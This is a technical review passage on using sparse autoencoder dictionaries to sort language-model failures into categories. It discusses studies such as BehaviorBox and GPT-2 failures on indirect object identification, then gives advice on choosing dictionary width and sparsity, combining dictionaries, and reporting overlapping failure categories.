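A high score means that both latents point towards the concept. The political latent had a low score with the time latent, while two real subtypes of time expressions had high scores.

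The same mistake is easy to make with failure categories. A latent that fires on most long prompts will seem to contain almost any narrow category found in them. Before reporting "list bans" as a subtype of a broader failure, an analyst should check that the two latents have similar directions as well as overlapping prompts, and read some of the shared prompts to see whether the broad label applies to them.

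## What dictionaries have failure studies used, and what did they find?

Failure studies have mostly used a single ordinary dictionary, not a nested one. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared how well pairs of language models predict individual words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for latents that separate GPT-2 small's failures on one task from its successes. Bohacek et al. and Jiang et al. used existing dictionaries to find weaknesses on benchmarks and differences between chat models. Outside text, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied a robot, and *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) studied image classifiers.

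| Subject | Vectors decomposed | Width | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction by two models | Word embeddings plus two probabilities | 3,000 | 50 per word on average |
| GPT-2 small on one task | The model's activations | 24,576 | Set by the existing dictionary |
| Benchmark weaknesses | Activations of Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2 | Over 45,000 or over 16,000 | Set by the existing dictionaries |
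| Differences between chat models | Activations of a separate reader model | 65,536 | Set by the existing dictionary |
| Robot control | The robot model's activations | 2,048 | 64 |
| Image classification | The classifier's activations | 49,152 | L1 penalty, then the top 300 per image |

### How BehaviorBox finds differences between two models

Tjuatja and Neubig compared pairs of models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, by the probability each model gave to the actual next word in a text. A higher probability means a better prediction. The models in a pair differed in size, in family, or in whether one had received extra training for conversation. The text contained about 80 million words from web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles.

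BehaviorBox describes each word in its context with 768 numbers from an embedding model called Longformer. It then appends one probability from each of the two models, which gives a vector of 770 numbers. A dictionary could reconstruct this vector fairly well without capturing the two probabilities, so BehaviorBox scales them up until they make up 70% of the vector's total magnitude.

The outcome therefore helps shape the latents, whereas HypotheSAEs trains its dictionary without the outcome. In a trial on 8 million words, giving the probabilities more weight produced groups in which the same model was more consistently better across the words, but the groups were less coherent in meaning. At a weight of 90%, about 60% of the latents were dead, compared with 4.5% at 70%.

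After training, the researchers collect up to 50 of the words on which each latent fires most strongly. They keep the latent if it meets either of two conditions:

- the median difference between the two models' probabilities is more than 0.1;
- the median difference between the logarithms of the probabilities is more than 1, so one model's probability is about 2.7 times the other's.

The second condition catches rare words that both models give low probabilities. The researchers first tried a t-test on the average difference, but it accepted latents for which neither model was consistently better. The two thresholds removed most latents for which neither model was better on at least 70% of the words.

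A language model then labelled the remaining groups and checked the labels, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones. This left between 9 and 45 categories per comparison, many of them very specific. One contained the word "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were", which the chat version of Llama 2 predicted better than the original. The median difference in probability was 0.14, and the chat version did better on 76% of the words. Other categories covered exclamation marks after emotional statements and the word "reached" when someone arrives at a destination.

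The dictionary's width is probably not the only reason the categories are so fine. With 80 million words and 50 of the 3,000 latents firing on each, the average latent fires on about 1.3 million words, but the labels and measured differences describe at most 50 of those words. The latent behind "if you were" may be much broader than its label, like the latent for European leaders that got a label about Napoleon.

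The 50 words also come from the text used to train the dictionary, so the differences might not hold on new text. Tjuatja and Neubig partly checked this by having the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models write freely. They picked eight strings from the categories and predicted which model would produce each one more often. Six predictions were significant at the 0.05 level, and three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

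### Why the researchers had to regroup the labels

The category lists contain many near-repeats. When the researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and OLMo, Llama did better on 29 categories, and 18 of their labels mention tab characters. These labels describe tabs in different contexts, such as between two speakers, in poetry or around chapter headings. This looks like feature splitting, although only a comparison with a narrower dictionary could confirm that one broad latent had divided.

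Other repeats are closer to exact copies. The smaller OLMo model did better than the larger one on five categories. Four of these were about references to original illustrations in HTML files, and all four had the same median difference, 0.944. Tjuatja and Neubig explain that repeated latents fire on many of the same words, and tend to appear when the difference between the models is large and the text contains many nearly identical passages.

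Lasso would tend to drop the copies, though not the fragments. BehaviorBox tests each latent separately, so both kinds stay on the list.

Including the probabilities may also split a category by the size of the difference. Two latents in the OLMo comparison have the same label, about double commas in church and marriage records, but their median differences are 0.63 and 0.34. The dictionary may have separated large and moderate differences within one type of text, which an analyst who wants to know which texts cause trouble would treat as one category.

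To make the results easier to understand, the researchers sorted the labels into broader groups. They used k-means, which clusters similar items, gave the list of labels to a language model, and inspected the results by hand. They grouped labels mainly by context, such as dialogue or bibliographic entries, but note that labels could be grouped by the form of the word instead. A label for commas in dialogue would then go with other comma labels rather than other dialogue labels.

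The dictionary therefore produced categories that were too fine to serve as a summary, and the broader groups depended on the researchers' choices. These groups are also based on labels rather than on the words that activate the latents. The published tables give a performance difference for each fine category but not for the broader groups, so a reader can't tell whether one model is better at dialogue overall.

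The repeats also make the number of categories hard to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models had almost identical perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of average prediction error, but comparing them produced 45 categories, more than any other comparison. Tjuatja and Neubig conclude that models with similar averages can still differ in many ways. The examples support this conclusion, but so many of the labels are about tabs that there are fewer than 45 separate differences.

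### How one word produced many failure latents in GPT-2

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Each prompt names two people and ends just before the name of the person who receives something, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". The model answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly and 61 incorrectly.

The researchers used an existing dictionary for the model's eighth layer and averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt. They compared failed and successful prompts using Cohen's d, the difference between the two mean activations divided by the pooled standard deviation. After correction for 24,576 tests, 146 latents differed significantly. For 105 latents, the absolute value of d was greater than 0.8, conventionally a large effect.

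The strongest latent had a d of 2.93. It fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Its automatic label described encryption and security keys, but in these prompts it responded to "the keys", one of eight objects that a person could hand over. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on 19 of the other 255, so the separation score is 0.933 − 0.075 = 0.86, far higher than in the invented examples above.

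Most of the other significant latents may reflect the same word. When the researchers removed the prompts about keys, only five latents remained significant. Part of this drop is due to weaker evidence, since only 19 failures were left, but the prediction results point the same way:

| Information used to predict failure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Strongest latent | 0.839 |
| Strongest 10 latents | 0.837 |
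| Strongest 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| Original activations, without the dictionary | 0.929 |

Checking whether a prompt mentions keys would give an AUC of 0.838. The ten strongest latents combined did no better, so they probably added nothing beyond the presence of that word. An analyst who counted each significant latent as a finding would report 146 findings, although the clearest result is a single problem word.

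One latent that fired more strongly on successes was easier to connect to the task. Its label was about offering or granting something, and its mean activation was 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. The researchers treat this as modest evidence that the latent helps with sentences about giving.

They also tested whether the "keys" latent caused the failures. Switching off this latent alone did not help, as correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. The cause may lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several latents.

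Moghadasi and Ghaderi also generated four new sets of 300 prompts. The failure rate on prompts about keys stayed between 75% and 93% across all five sets, but the latent that ranked first in the original set did not rank first in any of the new ones. They conclude that the behaviour is stable but the choice of latent is not. The latents that ranked first in the new sets were all among the five strongest in the original set, so they may respond to the same word as the original one. An analyst who first merged latents that fire on the same prompts might find the same category every time.

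### Turning tens of thousands of latents into a short list

Bohacek and colleagues applied their weighted score to ten benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and social bias. For Llama 3.1, the worst-scoring concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, cooking times in recipes, and checking for palindromes. The researchers sometimes used another language model to filter the concepts and group them into themes such as time or reasoning about letters.

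They point out that some of these themes match weaknesses already known from other research. This is limited validation, because a list of more than 45,000 concepts has many chances to match a known weakness. A language model also judged only 5% to 35% of the Llama dictionary's concepts relevant to any given benchmark.

This method can give narrow latents misleading scores because a concept's overall score averages only the benchmarks in which its latent fires. A latent that fires only in one difficult benchmark will score low even if the model does no worse on those questions than on the rest of the benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that a low score may mean a concept appears in hard questions rather than that it causes errors.

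Jiang and colleagues compared the responses of different models to the same prompts. For each latent, they calculated the share of one model's responses on which it fired and subtracted the highest such share among the other models. They rewrote the labels of the 200 latents with the largest differences, and a language model condensed the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checked every response for each proposed property. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests 20 percentage points more often than other leading models.

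This way of ranking latents is more sensitive to splitting than the separation score. If one model asks for clarification in 40% of its responses and another in 20%, a single latent for clarification would show a difference of 20 percentage points. If eight latents shared these responses equally without overlap, each would show only 2.5 points, and a behavior that differs less between the models but has a single latent could rank above all eight. A broad label could still recover the full difference, but only if at least one of the eight ranks in the top 200.

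The same dictionary helped the researchers work out when Tulu 3, a model trained to follow instructions, used the odd phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answers. In its training data, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the response, because many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase. Tests with new prompts showed that the model used the phrase mainly when a question had several parts and involved a character, including in some coding questions. The researchers found this combination by following up several latents rather than relying on one.

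### Comparisons from robots and images

Rogers and colleagues recorded 500 attempts by a robot-control model at ten simulated household tasks, about half of them successful. For each latent, they examined the 30 attempts with the highest sustained activation. For one latent, 29 of these attempts were failures, spread over four tasks. This latent often fired when the robot had stopped moving near an object, but in one task it fired when the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning varied between tasks.

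Three other latents also marked 29 failures out of 30, but each did so within a single task. The examples the researchers interpreted for these latents all came from a task with a 12% success rate. If all 30 attempts came from that task, a random selection would include at least 29 failures about 3% of the time. With 2,048 latents, some could mark that many failures just by firing in a difficult task.

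The latents predicted failure about as well as the original activations, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, much like the result for GPT-2. Ma and colleagues found a larger difference when predicting errors by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On one set of images, their latents reached an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.776 for the original activations. Most of this improvement came from retraining the dictionary using records of which images CLIP got wrong. Before the retraining, the latents' AUC was 0.821.

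Retraining also made the latents more specific without changing the width. The images that most strongly activated a latent came from fewer classes on average. When CLIP made errors, it activated fewer latents tied to a particular class and more that were ambiguous or related to image style. This describes failures in general, so it is much coarser than the categories BehaviorBox found, even though the dictionary had 16 times as many latents.

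### Has anyone measured the effect of width?

None of these studies measured how dictionary size changes the failure categories. Tjuatja and Neubig came closest by also trying dictionaries with 4,000 and 5,000 latents, and sparsity levels of 10 and 25. They found no consistent pattern in the number or type of categories, but did not publish the counts.

This is weak evidence that width doesn't matter, because the widest dictionary was less than twice the size of the narrowest. Studies of splitting have compared dictionaries whose widths differed by a factor of more than 100. The categories in BehaviorBox also changed with the random seed, which could hide a modest effect of width.

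Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis of Llama with a dictionary for Gemma 2. The Llama dictionary had 2.8 times as many concepts, but the two analyses led to similar themes. Some categories did differ in breadth. For example, a Llama latent for explaining how long something takes corresponded to a broader Gemma latent for dates and sequences of numbers. Feature splitting would produce this kind of difference, but the dictionaries are also for different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dictionary size.

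Ma and colleagues varied how many latents they kept for each image, from 50 to all 49,152, and predicted failures most accurately with 300. The dictionary stayed the same width, so this test could not show whether a category would split or lose cases in a wider one. Jiang and colleagues name absorption as a weakness of their method and suggest trying other dictionary sizes. A direct test would use the same vectors and failure records, train several dictionaries at each width with different seeds, and compare which failed prompts end up in each category.

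## How should an analyst choose a dictionary size or combine dictionaries?

Without a direct comparison of widths on failure data, an analyst has to rely on general advice and tests with the available data. Movva and colleagues choose the width M and the sparsity level k by how well the resulting latents predict an outcome. In a failure analysis, that outcome would be whether the model failed.

### Tuning width and sparsity on validation data

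The procedure starts from H, the number of hypotheses the analyst wants, and has four steps:

1. Train one dictionary for each combination of M and k. Movva and colleagues try only powers of two, which keeps the number of combinations manageable.
2. For each dictionary, fit a Lasso regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, and adjust the penalty until exactly H latents have non-zero coefficients.
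3. Use the regression to predict the outcome on validation texts. Measure the AUC, or the share of variance explained if the outcome is a number such as a star rating.
4. Keep the combination with the best score.

They chose these settings for their six tasks:

| Task | Training texts (approximate) | H | Chosen (M, k) | Texts on which an average latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, 5 topics (Wiki-5) | 8,000 | 5 | (32, 4) | 12.5% |
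| Wikipedia articles, 15 topics (Wiki-15) | 8,000 | 15 | (64, 4) | 6.3% |
| Congressional bills | 17,000 | 5 | (64, 4) | 6.3% |
| News headlines | 14,000 | 20 | (256, 8) and (32, 4) | 3.1% and 12.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 200,000 | 20 | (1024, 32) | 3.1% |
| Congressional speeches | 114,000 | 20 | (4096, 32) | 0.8% |

The two Wikipedia tasks use the same articles, but the chosen width doubled when H rose from 5 to 15. One likely reason is that a small H leaves little room for split features. In the invented example, a single latent for negated instructions takes one of the H places, while its eight fragments need eight places to carry the same information. The target also changed between the tasks, so H may not fully explain the change in width.

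The documentation for *HypotheSAEs* advises raising k for longer or more complex texts, with values from 1 to 32 typically working well. But the chosen values don't depend on length alone. The wider of the two dictionaries for headlines has k = 8, while the dictionaries for much longer Wikipedia articles have k = 4, perhaps because recognising an article's topic takes few concepts.

This procedure does little to detect absorption. In the earlier example, a latent for list bans absorbed 100 prompts from the broad latent for negated instructions. A regression on these two latents can make the same predictions as it would if the broad latent were complete, because the two latents distinguish the same three groups of prompts in both cases. The validation score would be the same, even though the broad category is missing a quarter of its cases.

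Small differences in the score may also be due to chance. With 2,000 validation prompts, 200 of them failures, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02. Comparing dictionaries on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but choosing the best of 20 or 30 scores still favours dictionaries that scored well by chance. An analyst should treat dictionaries with similar scores as tied, and measure the final failure rates on prompts that were not used to make the choice.

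### How much width can a dataset support?

The *HypotheSAEs* documentation suggests 64 latents for about 1,000 texts, 256 for about 10,000 and 1,024 for about 100,000, but these rules of thumb are only a starting point. Movva and colleagues settled on 32 latents for the 8,000 Wikipedia articles in the five-topic task, an eighth of the number suggested for 10,000 texts. They settled on 4,096 for the 114,000 speech excerpts, four times the number suggested for 100,000 texts.

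Larger datasets can support wider dictionaries partly because an analyst needs enough prompts to test each narrow category. Suppose the analyst holds out 2,000 prompts, the model fails on 10% of them, and a category must reach a p-value of 0.0025. With k = 8, a latent of average size would need roughly these failure rates to reach the threshold:

| Width | Average held-out prompts per latent | Failure rate needed |
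|---|---|---|
| 64 | 250 | 15% |
| 256 | 63 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 33% |

If its latent were of average size, a cause with a 20% failure rate would therefore pass easily at the smallest width and usually fail at the largest. Latent sizes vary a lot, so a wide dictionary may still contain some latents broad enough to test. The calculation also assumes that the label fits the same prompts that the latent activates on.

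Studies of a model's own activations often follow a different convention. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes dictionaries with four times as many latents as the vector has numbers, and a sparsity penalty chosen so that about 50 latents fire on each vector. For one robot model, each dictionary was trained on three to four million vectors. The same rule would give 6,144 latents for embeddings of 1,536 numbers. If 50 of them fired on each prompt, an average latent would fire on only about 16 of 2,000 held-out prompts.

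In the same robot study, an offset shared by all the vectors from a physical robot made up 88–95% of each vector's length, and no penalty produced the intended sparsity while that offset was present. An analyst should therefore check for a large shared offset before comparing values of k. HypotheSAEs allows for one by starting the dictionary's constant term b at a central point of the training embeddings.

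### Joining a narrow and a wide dictionary

Sometimes an analyst wants categories at more than one level of detail. Movva and colleagues give the example of "mentions prices" and "mentions that the cocktails were cheap during happy hour". A single large dictionary may learn only the more specific one. A simple alternative to a Matryoshka SAE is to train dictionaries of different sizes, place their activations side by side in one table, and select latents from it.

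For news headlines, they joined a dictionary of 256 latents with one of 32, which gave a table of 288 columns in which up to 12 latents fired on each headline. They report that this improved the validation AUC but do not say by how much.

In a failure analysis, the main benefit of combining a wide dictionary with a narrow one would be a second chance to find a broad cause. If the wide dictionary splits negated instructions into eight latents that are each too weak to pass a test, the narrow one may still have a single latent for negated instructions.

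Adding smaller dictionaries to the widest one makes the correction for multiple testing only slightly stricter. Six dictionaries with widths doubling from 32 to 1,024 have 2,016 latents in total, less than twice as many as the widest one alone. If the analyst tests every latent with a Bonferroni correction, the z-score needed for significance rises from about 4.1 to 4.2.

Duplicates are a bigger problem, because the same broad latent could appear in several of the six dictionaries, and a ranking by correlation or separation score would place all the copies near the top. Lasso tends to keep only one of them. An analyst who prefers a ranking should first group latents that fire on nearly the same prompts and keep one from each group.

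Lasso favours latents with larger activations, which is a problem when dictionaries are joined. When only four latents fire on a text, each has to account for more of the embedding than when 32 do, so latents from the sparser dictionary will probably have larger activations. Rescaling every column to the same standard deviation removes this advantage, but Lasso then admits latents in order of their correlation with failure instead of their covariance with it. Rare latents with high failure rates would move up the list. Neither order is right for every analysis, so the analyst should decide before looking at the results whether to rescale.

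Bussmann and Leask combine dictionaries more selectively, starting with the narrowest and adding only latents from wider dictionaries whose directions have a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already included. A combined dictionary of 40,214 latents reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than an ordinary one with 98,304, partly because more latents fired on each token. The rule keeps out most duplicates, but it can discard useful subdivisions. If a narrow dictionary has a latent for negated instructions, the rule may exclude similar latents for format bans and topic bans, leaving the analyst unable to compare their failure rates.

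A third approach combines dictionaries of equal width. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that taking a weighted sum of several dictionaries' reconstructions is equivalent to putting their latents side by side in one larger dictionary. They test two versions:

- In naive bagging, the dictionaries differ only in their random starting weights. They can learn different features, but also many of the same ones.
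- In boosting, each new dictionary learns to reconstruct what the previous ones left out, which reduces duplication.

Boosting could help with rare causes because the second dictionary is trained on what the first fails to reconstruct. Suppose an embedding contains a common feature with strength 3 and a perpendicular rare feature with strength 1, so the rare feature accounts for only 10% of the squared length. If the first dictionary reconstructs the common feature perfectly and misses the rare one, the second dictionary's input is the rare feature alone. In practice, the first dictionary also makes errors on common features, so some latents in the second may represent those errors instead of features a person could name.

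Gadgil and colleagues compared both versions with a single dictionary that had the same total number of latents. They report that the combined dictionaries reconstructed activations better, had more stable latents, and were better at detecting concepts and removing misleading correlations. They did not test failure categories or combine different widths, so their results support using several dictionaries more strongly than they support the particular combination used for headlines.

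### Reporting overlapping categories

Joined dictionaries produce categories that overlap. Some of these are nested, as list bans are within negated instructions, while others share only some of their prompts. Suppose the analyst also finds that the model fails on 150 of 1,000 very long prompts, and that 50 of these contain a negated instruction. A report could show the categories like this:

| Category | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
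|---|---|---|---|
| Negated instructions, all | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| – list bans | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| – other negated instructions | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Very long prompts, all | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Both negated and very long | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| At least one of the above | 1,350 | 210 | 16% |
| None of the above | 8,650 | 790 | 9% |

The total of 210 failures is the 80 from negated instructions plus the 150 from long prompts, minus the 20 that belong to both categories. The 80 already includes the list-ban failures. Only the last two rows add up to the full 10,000 prompts and 1,000 failures.

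The counts should come from annotated labels instead of the latents. A broad latent from one dictionary may miss prompts on which a narrow latent from another fires, so the narrow category could appear to lie partly outside the broad one. Annotators can also apply labels inconsistently, for example by marking a prompt as a list ban but not as a negated instruction. The analyst can fix this by counting every list ban as a negated instruction.

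To decide whether a child category deserves its own row, the analyst should compare its failure rate with that of the rest of its parent category. List bans fail 20 percentage points more often than other negated instructions, which is unlikely to be chance (z = 4.3). If the two rates were similar, a separate row would be useful only if list bans needed a different fix.

### Is the dictionary the weak point?

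Changing the dictionary width isn't always the right fix for a poor set of categories. As described earlier, Movva and colleagues lost predictive information at a different step for each of their three real datasets, and each loss needs a different remedy.

On news headlines, the 288 latents gave a lower AUC than the embeddings. Wider dictionaries did not raise the AUC, perhaps because 14,000 headlines were too few to train them. The 288 latents already came from two dictionaries, so combining the two did not close the gap either. An analyst with this result should try adding prompts before adding latents.

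On restaurant reviews, the main loss came at the labelling step, so retraining the dictionary would probably not help much. It might help to use better labels, a better annotation model, or annotations that record how strongly a text shows the concept instead of only whether it does.

On congressional speeches, the only loss came from reducing 4,096 latents to 20, so the remedy is a larger H. Movva and colleagues suggest that if the labels predict the outcome about as well as the embeddings do, there may be little left to find in the data.

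Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, use a formal test instead of a fixed H. They study how to estimate the effect of a treatment when the text also influences who receives it. They relax a Lasso penalty step by step to let more latents into the regression, and stop when a test on separate texts shows no evidence that the remaining latents add information about the treatment. If the procedure keeps every latent, they suspect that M is too small. Stopping earlier doesn't prove that M is large enough, because the whole dictionary may lack the relevant information.

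An analyst could run the same test with failure in place of treatment. The test compares a regression on the chosen latents with a regression on all of them, so it needs far more failures than latents. With 200 failures in the test set, an analyst could use it on a dictionary of at most 32 latents.

### Does accurate prediction lead to the right dictionary?

Tuning for AUC favours dictionaries that capture common causes. For a category that a prompt is either in or out of, with N prompts and an overall failure rate p,

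AUC − 0.5 = excess failures / (2 × N × p × (1 − p))

where the excess failures are those beyond the number that the overall failure rate would predict for a category of that size.

In the invented example, the overall rate predicts 40 failures among the 400 prompts with a negated instruction. The model fails on 80, so there are 40 excess failures. Suppose that 20 other prompts ask for a child's dose of a medicine, and the model fails on 18 of them. The overall rate predicts 2, so there are 16 excess failures.

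| Category | Failure rate | Excess failures | AUC of the category alone | Variance in failure explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated instructions | 20% | 40 | 0.522 | 0.5% |
| Children's doses | 90% | 16 | 0.509 | 1.4% |

Suppose two dictionaries are equal except that one has a latent for negated instructions and the other has a latent for children's doses. Tuning by AUC would select the dictionary with the negation latent, while tuning by variance explained would select the other, so the preference for common causes depends partly on the measure. But if the latents are on or off and the analyst does not rescale them, Lasso also selects them roughly in order of excess failures, so with a small H the latent for doses might be left out of the regression.

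Both measures treat every failure as equally serious. An analyst could instead predict a severity score, but the result would depend heavily on the weights. If each wrong dose counted ten times as much as any other failure, the wrong-dose category would explain about 60% of the variance in severity, and the negated-instruction category only 0.1%. Tuning would then focus almost entirely on wrong doses. A separate search that targets only the serious failures avoids combining the two aims in a single number.

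Labels that explain very little can also predict accurately. On restaurant reviews, the rival method HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variance in ratings than HypotheSAEs did (77.5% against 75.5%). Movva and colleagues point out that its most predictive hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, almost restate the rating. This is one reason they also count how many distinct hypotheses are significant. In a failure analysis, a label such as "difficult question" might predict errors well without suggesting what to fix.

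### Other ways to choose

Prediction is one of several criteria an analyst could use:

| Criterion | What the analyst needs | What it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Failure records for validation prompts | Common causes, when measured by AUC | Can miss rare, serious causes |
| Stability | Several training runs | Latents that fire often | Can favour latents that are consistently mixed |
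| Coverage of known failures | A list of failures and their causes | Causes similar to those on the list | Weak evidence about unknown causes |
| Useful level of detail | Knowledge of the possible fixes | Categories that match a fix | Depends on judgment |

These criteria are most useful at different stages. An analyst can use prediction to rule out dictionaries that carry little information about failure, and known failures to help choose among the rest. Stability is better suited to judging individual categories, and the useful level of detail matters most when the analyst decides what to report.

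An analyst can also choose a dictionary without using the failure records. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses two measures that need no labels to choose a training penalty. The researchers considered only dictionaries that reconstructed their inputs at least as well as one trained without the penalty, then took the one whose latents were most specific to a single concept. Because they chose without labels, they could still use the same data for tests that needed them. An analyst with only a few hundred failures would not have to set some aside for tuning, but the chosen dictionary might fit the failures poorly.

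*SynthSAEBench* (2026) adds to the evidence that reconstruction alone is a poor guide to the quality of latents. On artificial data with known features, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while a design that selects latents one at a time had the best reconstruction but poor latents. Average interpretability scores can also mislead, since *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that a dictionary's scored latents can look coherent even when few have enough examples to score. It recommends also checking how much of the dictionary is in use.

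It makes more sense to choose a dictionary on grounds other than stability, then check whether each important category reappears. A latent can recur consistently and still mix several causes, and latents for rare causes are less likely to recur.

Guo and colleagues show how to make this check fair when using existing dictionaries. They set a rule for picking the second dictionary before looking at the results, because an analyst could otherwise try several and report only the one that agreed. The second dictionary had to come from the same place in the model, have a different width, and have an average number of firing latents as close as possible to that of the first. They also excluded any dictionary that left more than half the variance unexplained, or more than twice as much as the first did. This ruled out one GPT-2 dictionary, which left 73% unexplained when the limit was 28%.

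An analyst could choose a dictionary by how many known failures it recovers, though none of the failure studies described here did so. This would involve collecting failures whose cause is already clear and checking whether each dictionary has a latent that fires on those prompts and few others. A short list of failures gives an imprecise estimate of recall. If a latent fires on 15 of 20 known cases, its recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%.

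When there are too few known failures, the analyst can simulate some. Zhong and colleagues tested their method on real texts with simulated outcomes, so they knew which topics influenced the results. One test used a common topic, computers, and another a less common one, religion. An analyst could pick a property found in only 20 prompts, mark 18 of them as failed along with 10% of the prompts that lack the property, and see which dictionaries recover it. This would test whether the tuning procedure misses rare causes.

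A simulation with a single cause may be too easy. Zhong and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives when one topic influenced the outcome, but its results were mixed when texts could have several topics at once. A prompt can also fail for several reasons at once, so the simulation should include some overlapping causes.

The level of detail an analyst needs depends on the question. Peng and colleagues describe a study of how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. After the first line, a latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the model ended the second line with that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would have been too broad to suggest this.

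How specific failure categories need to be usually depends on what the team can change. The category "negated instructions" may be enough for a team that can only add a general warning to its prompts, but a team that writes training examples needs to know that bans on lists fail most often. Both teams could start from the same dictionary, since the analyst can merge categories after annotation or broaden labels by showing the labelling model more varied examples. Recovering a distinction that the dictionary never learned is much harder, so when two dictionaries predict failure equally well, the wider one is often the safer choice, provided its categories contain enough prompts to test.
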